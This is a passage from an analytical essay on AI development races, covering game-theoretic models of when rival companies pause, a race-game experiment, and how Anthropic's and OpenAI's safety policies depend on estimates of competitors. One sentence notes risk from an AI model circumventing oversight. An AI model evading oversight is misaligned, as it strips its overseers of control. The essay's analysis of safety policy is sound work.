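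That is a very long delay, because the average time until disaster at this level of risk is one unit. So slow detection alone is not much of an obstacle in this example. The companies have a strong reason to stop, since a safe future is worth 10 times a company's current profit flow, while racing forever is worth only about 1.2 times that flow. A company that was more impatient, or thought disaster less likely, would need faster detection.

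Even when detection is fast enough to make both companies stop eventually, they may go too far before they do. Each would rather the other stopped first, so both may wait. Faster detection shortens this wait.

### Doubting that a rival would ever stop

A company may also misjudge its rival's intentions. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a company is a "crazy type" that keeps going whatever its rival does. An ordinary company would stop if it expected its rival to stop too, but it can't tell which type its rival is. Their results fall into three zones, depending on how likely the ordinary company thinks it is that its rival is also ordinary. The table uses their example with an average detection time of two units.

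| Chance that the rival is an ordinary company | Result |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both companies always race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Ordinary companies can stop together, but they can also race until disaster |
| Above about 17% | Stopping first can pay, and two ordinary companies become less likely to race forever as trust rises |

If each company thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is ordinary, the probability that two ordinary companies race forever is at most about 4%. These percentages come from invented values for profit and risk, so they don't indicate how much real companies need to trust each other. They do show that when a disaster would harm the companies far more than racing could benefit them, a little trust may be enough to make an endless race unlikely.

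This part of the model comes closest to describing misjudgement. If two ordinary companies each think there is only a 5% chance that the other would ever stop, they will race to disaster, although each would have stopped if it had known what the other was like. Their 5% might be a reasonable estimate for companies in general, but it is badly wrong for this pair. This can happen even if neither company overestimates the other's technology.

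Faster detection can make things worse before it makes them better. The table below shows what happens in the same example as news arrives faster, if each company thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is ordinary.

| Average time to detect that a rival has stopped | What ordinary companies can do |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 units | Stop together at an agreed time |
| About 0.6 to 2.3 units | Only race until disaster |
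| Less than about 0.6 units | Stop first and expect an ordinary rival to follow |

When detection is slow, a company that waits for proof that its rival has stopped runs a large risk in the meantime, so it may prefer to stop at the agreed time without proof. Faster detection makes waiting less risky, so each company waits for the other and the agreement collapses. If detection becomes faster still, a company can accept stopping first, because an ordinary rival will soon see that it has stopped and follow.

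In this example, the harmful effect appears only if companies put the chance that a rival is ordinary between about 7% and 12%. Companies that trust their rivals more than that don't lose the ability to stop as detection improves. The result therefore suggests that partial monitoring can do harm when companies barely trust each other, but it is a weak argument against monitoring in general.

The model also assumes that news of a rival stopping is always true, but a real company might mistake a delayed product for a pause, as outsiders could have done with Meta before Muse Spark. The model treats stopping as permanent, too. Fudenberg and Koh note that if companies could start again, the threat of restarting might support an earlier stop or prolong the race.

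### Why hidden models make restraint harder

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model companies that can slow, pause and resume AI development. Safety research advances at a steady speed, slower than a racing company can develop AI. A disaster is possible only if the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether the companies will pace themselves to match it.

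Whether misjudging a rival makes a developer take more risk depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low, companies can't keep to the safe pace, because either would gain by going faster. At intermediate levels, racing and keeping to the safe pace are both equilibria, so what each company expects of the other matters. If the danger is high enough, racing regardless of what the other company does is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping to the safe pace is. Suppose safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development, a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. The intermediate range then runs from a danger level of 0.5 to 1.

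A company that expects its rival to race may therefore race too, even when both would be better off pacing. As in the model with crazy types, an estimate of a rival's intentions can be partly self-fulfilling.

Fudenberg and Koh then add a lag between developing a model internally and deploying it. During the lag, a company's rival can't see the new model, which earns no money and creates no risk until it is deployed. A company that secretly speeds up can therefore build a larger lead before its rival responds by racing too.

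If the danger is too low for pacing anyway, the lag makes no difference. If the danger is high, pacing can survive any lag, because racing wouldn't pay even against a rival that never responded. In between, pacing works only if the lag is below a certain limit. With the profit rates and safety speed above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant danger whenever AI is ahead of safety research, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives these limits:

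| Danger level | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 units of time |
| 0.75 | 0.27 units |
| 0.9 | 0.61 units |

The units are arbitrary, so we can't convert them into months, but the pattern is that companies that see less danger in racing need to reveal their models sooner. If two companies disagree about the danger, the one that worries less would be the first to find cheating worthwhile. Racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so revealing models quickly makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

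The companies in this model also judge each other correctly. Each knows how long the lag is and, as long as both keep to the agreement, is right about what the other is doing. The lag causes trouble because it makes cheating more profitable.

False beliefs could also end restraint by mistake. In the strategy that supports pacing with a lag, a company that sees evidence of cheating races from then on. A company might wrongly conclude that its rival had cheated, perhaps because a test overstated the rival's progress, and start racing. Its rival would see this and race too. Companies could reduce this danger by checking the evidence before responding, or by speeding up only temporarily, but slower or weaker responses would also make real cheating more attractive.

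### An experiment with a simple race

These models assume that companies work out their best strategy. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied what people actually do. They recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more straight away. The race lasted at least five rounds. After five rounds, and after each one that followed, it had a 20% chance of ending, so the average race lasted nine rounds.

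The player who got further won 100 units of the game's currency, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner or a player who tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before running the experiment, and the data supported none of them. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected people who were more willing to take risks in a separate task to choose unsafe development more often, but found no significant link. They added the 10% group later.

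The game's rules may help explain the first result. In a nine-round race against a player who always chooses safe development, a single unsafe choice is enough to win. Even in the 90% group, that choice brings only a 10% chance of a setback and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 units to about 99. A little risk therefore paid well in every group.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the strongest was that players tended to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had. If a player had chosen safe development in the previous round and the two were level, an unsafe choice by the opponent was associated with 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round. This pattern appeared in every version of the analysis that included the opponent's last choice.

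The evidence on the effect of falling behind, the idea in the paper's title, is weaker. When both players had just played safely, players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. This result was barely statistically significant in the full analysis, which took account of first-round choices (p = 0.048), and not significant in the analysis that left them out (p = 0.113). The estimated effect also depended on the player's own last choice. The estimates imply that being ahead made another unsafe choice slightly more likely for a player who had just chosen unsafe development while the opponent played safely.

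The researchers found these patterns after their original hypotheses had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. The patterns can't establish cause and effect, because each choice depended on what had happened earlier in the race. The participants were members of the public playing a short game in which a setback harmed only the player who suffered it. A manager at an AI company has to consider colleagues, lawyers and regulators, and a serious accident could harm many other people.

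The experiment doesn't test misjudgement, because players could see their opponent's last choice, progress and accumulated risk. If people do copy an opponent's unsafe choices, a false report that a rival had cut its safety testing might have the same effect as a true one, because people respond to what they believe. Researchers could test this by giving some players an inaccurate or vague figure for their opponent's progress and comparing their choices with those of players who saw the true figure.

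## Which safety decisions rest on these estimates, and could the estimates be checked?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a safety policy in which some precautions depend on what other developers are doing. A company that misjudges its rivals could therefore drop a precaution, or hold back a model for no good reason, while following its own rules.

### Anthropic's "significant lead"

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. Until February 2026, the policy included a promise to pause, whatever competitors did, if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises the company's argument that a developer that slowed down alone would fall behind and less responsible developers would take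 the lead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, contains commitments that apply only in certain situations. Two of them concern "highly capable" models. Anthropic will say it has reached that level if its models could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is a plausible cause.

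| Situation | Commitment | If Anthropic thinks too highly of its rivals | If it thinks too little of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is about to | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a "significant lead" | It goes ahead without the strong argument | It waits, and a less careful rival may overtake it |
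| It has "strong evidence" that every competitor at or near that level has contained the risk | Match their precautions, delaying if necessary | It delays to match precautions that don't exist | It takes fewer precautions than its rivals |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard, which it could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay | It copies a safeguard no better than its own | It misses a useful safeguard |

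Uncertainty alone can release Anthropic from the first two commitments, even if its estimates contain no mistakes. If it can't tell what OpenAI has in training, it has no clear evidence of a lead and no duty to wait. If it is 90% confident about each of five competitors separately that the company is far from a highly capable model, and these judgements are independent, it can be only 59% confident that all five are. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a situation applies, and will have to use its best judgement.

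The Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, decides how to interpret the policy. The officer and the chief executive also have the final say on the risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models, it must also describe how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors' and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust helps choose Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

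Outside experts must review an Anthropic risk report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. They see a nearly complete copy, but its information about rivals is limited to what Anthropic knows. They could spot bad reasoning about OpenAI's next model, but couldn't check the facts behind that reasoning.

### A delay of six weeks

Anthropic may already have reached the level at which these commitments matter. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had crossed its early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seems to have been crossed. If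 she is right, Anthropic's duty to delay depends on what it believes about its rivals.

In November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could improve security and alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei called the delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Amodei put the gap between American and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months.

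If its American rivals are that close, Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that none of them will soon build a highly capable model. So the policy probably didn't require the delay, although it allows Anthropic to pause at any time.

Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. At the frontier's recent pace, scores on Epoch AI's index rise about 1.7 points in that time, less than the margin of error on a single model's score. Anthropic therefore couldn't tell from public scores whether it would lose its lead by delaying. Amodei's estimate of the lead over China is also the range that Kimi K3 gave reason to doubt in July. If he has overestimated that lead, the delay is riskier for Anthropic's position than he thinks. He also had a reason to describe his American rivals as close, since that makes the delay look like a bigger sacrifice.

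Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also values the lead because he thinks a company that develops AI responsibly can do more to raise other developers' standards if it is ahead. He admits that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can raise others' standards to some extent from behind. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this second point as a reason not to race for first place.

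### When OpenAI may relax its rules

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has depended partly on what its rivals release. When it announced that version, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

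OpenAI is less likely to misjudge a rival under this clause than Anthropic is under its own, because the clause applies only once the rival has released something OpenAI can test. But while OpenAI can find out what the model refuses to do, it can't see from outside how closely the rival monitors customers or how quickly it bans them. If OpenAI underrates the rival's safeguards, it may relax its own without good reason, and a third company could then cite that to justify doing the same. If OpenAI overrates them, it keeps stricter safeguards than the clause requires and may lose some customers as a result.

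The public would learn that OpenAI had made an adjustment, but none of the four conditions requires an outsider to confirm that OpenAI was right about the rival. The wording of the conditions may also change. OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it.

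Google DeepMind warned in the 2025 version of its safety policy that its use of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In Meta's 2025 version, the most serious risk category was for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so Meta's judgement depended partly on what people could already do with other companies' models.

### Evaluators inside the company

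*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in September that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, much as some regulators place supervisors inside banks. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately, and OpenAI promised to do something similar.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR staff can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but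 it can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticise publicly without revealing the redacted material.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR was then the only evaluator with that much access. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels need the company's permission to publish. Reuters also reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that experts worry about companies choosing their own evaluators.

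The best example of what inside access can reveal comes from a separate METR investigation that began before Amodei's proposal. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists several that a competitor would want to know:

- Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on its own version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
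- Faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.
- Anthropic had three recent unreleased models, and had finished training the last of them in September or October.
- Staff who used its most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, on average.

The last figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it is weak evidence of Anthropic's real speed. But a competitor would have struggled to learn any of this from Anthropic's products. thezvi argues in his post on the findings that someone looking only at the public models could have believed the pace hadn't changed, apart from a jump with Mythos.

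METR also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public report in August described AI as speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. A rival that relied on the public version could have underestimated Anthropic's pace.

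METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, before publication, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that revealing what was driving the speed-up would risk giving others "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

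His concern is reasonable, but the company being judged also decided how much of the evidence outsiders could see. Full access did not remove all doubt either, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR also can't tell how large Anthropic's lead is from its access to Anthropic alone, because the lead depends on how far OpenAI and Google have got. An evaluator would need similar access to every leading company. An evaluator who knew that much would be a target for spies and could later take a job with a competitor.

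### Government testers and reporting laws

Government institutes can better compare companies because they can give several companies' models the same tests. Britain's AISI did this with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so OpenAI could learn how its model compared with Mythos Preview, which few outsiders could use. But an institute that relies on companies' cooperation can test only the models they choose to share, which may not include models still in training.

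Amodei wants testing to be compulsory. According to Mathur, Amodei's proposal would let regulators block a model's training, internal use or release if they judged the risk unacceptable. Regulators with those powers would have to examine unreleased models, so they might know who was ahead before the companies did. They could use that knowledge without publishing it, although officials could leak it.

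Existing laws give governments much less information. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, which protects trade secrets but means rivals learn nothing from them. Officials may learn from a summary that a company sees little danger in its internal model without learning how far ahead of its products the model is.

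Companies also interpret their duties narrowly. OpenAI applies its framework for complying with the Californian and European rules to released models, but to internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complains that the company's equivalent document contains nothing binding about internal use.

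Anthropic goes further in its voluntary policy, promising to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed. A competitor could learn from the analysis that such a model existed, but Anthropic decides whether a model meets the test.

A duty to report training runs would leave less to a company's judgement. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the federal government about runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, which would probably have covered GPT-4.5. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union still requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations. The EU's rules apply mainly to companies that sell models in Europe, so it's unclear how far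 they apply to a model that a company keeps to itself. Under either rule, officials would learn how much compute a company had used but not how capable the model was.

### Data centres and spies

Officials could also use checks at the data centre to verify a developer's account of its training runs. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a record of the model they are training, so that inspectors could compare it with what the developer had reported. This would help to show whether a company had stopped training a model, which satellite pictures can't do. Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that rivals need prompt, reliable news of a pause before they will risk pausing themselves.

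Inspections would bring outsiders close to a company's most valuable secrets just as companies are trying to keep people out. Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, to stop hackers from stealing the models or the technology behind them. If these measures work, they will also stop some of the leaks that rivals and journalists rely on, so outside estimates of Anthropic may become less accurate unless evaluators or inspectors supply the missing information.

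Inspections would be hardest to arrange in China, where American intelligence agencies could help most. They can intercept messages and recruit sources inside companies. But the Corona satellites settled the missile question by photographing launch sites, and satellite photographs can't show how capable a model is. In 2026 the agencies reportedly expected China to close the gap in AI more slowly than it did.

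The agencies also can't tell American developers everything they know without endangering their sources. A selective account could mislead a lab, as one misled RAND. The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but neither has to tell the other how capable its models are.

### What competitors may tell each other

The companies could exchange the information, but competition law limits what they can share. Competitors could break the law by agreeing to delay their products or by swapping release plans. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination on the pace of AI are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

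Until 2023, US Justice Department guidance treated some exchanges of information as low-risk. The guidance was written for health care but widely used elsewhere. It required that a third party collect the data, and that the data be more than three months old and come from at least five companies. Frontier developers would struggle to share useful information under those conditions, because there are only a handful of them and a company's entire lead can be three months.

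A company can publish its own figures instead. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that in November OpenAI showed how the perplexity of its pre-trained models had improved over time, and proposed that other developers do the same so that the industry could use the measure to pace itself. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Competitors could use it to compare their pre-training directly if they all tested on the same text and adjusted for differences in how their models split it into tokens. But it would miss most of the gains from post-training, as with GPT-5.

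An evaluator with access to several companies could limit what it reveals by answering only one question, such as whether any competitor is within six months of a highly capable model. That is close to what Anthropic needs to know to apply its lead clause. Lawyers would still have to make sure the evaluator wasn't helping competitors coordinate illegally.

Even a one-word answer from the evaluator could make the race more dangerous. If the answer were "yes", Anthropic would be released from its duty to delay, but it would also learn that a rival was close, which in some of the models of AI races leads developers to cut precautions. The evaluator could try to prevent this by telling only the people who decide on safety delays, and not those who plan the next model, but Anthropic's chief executive has a final say in both.
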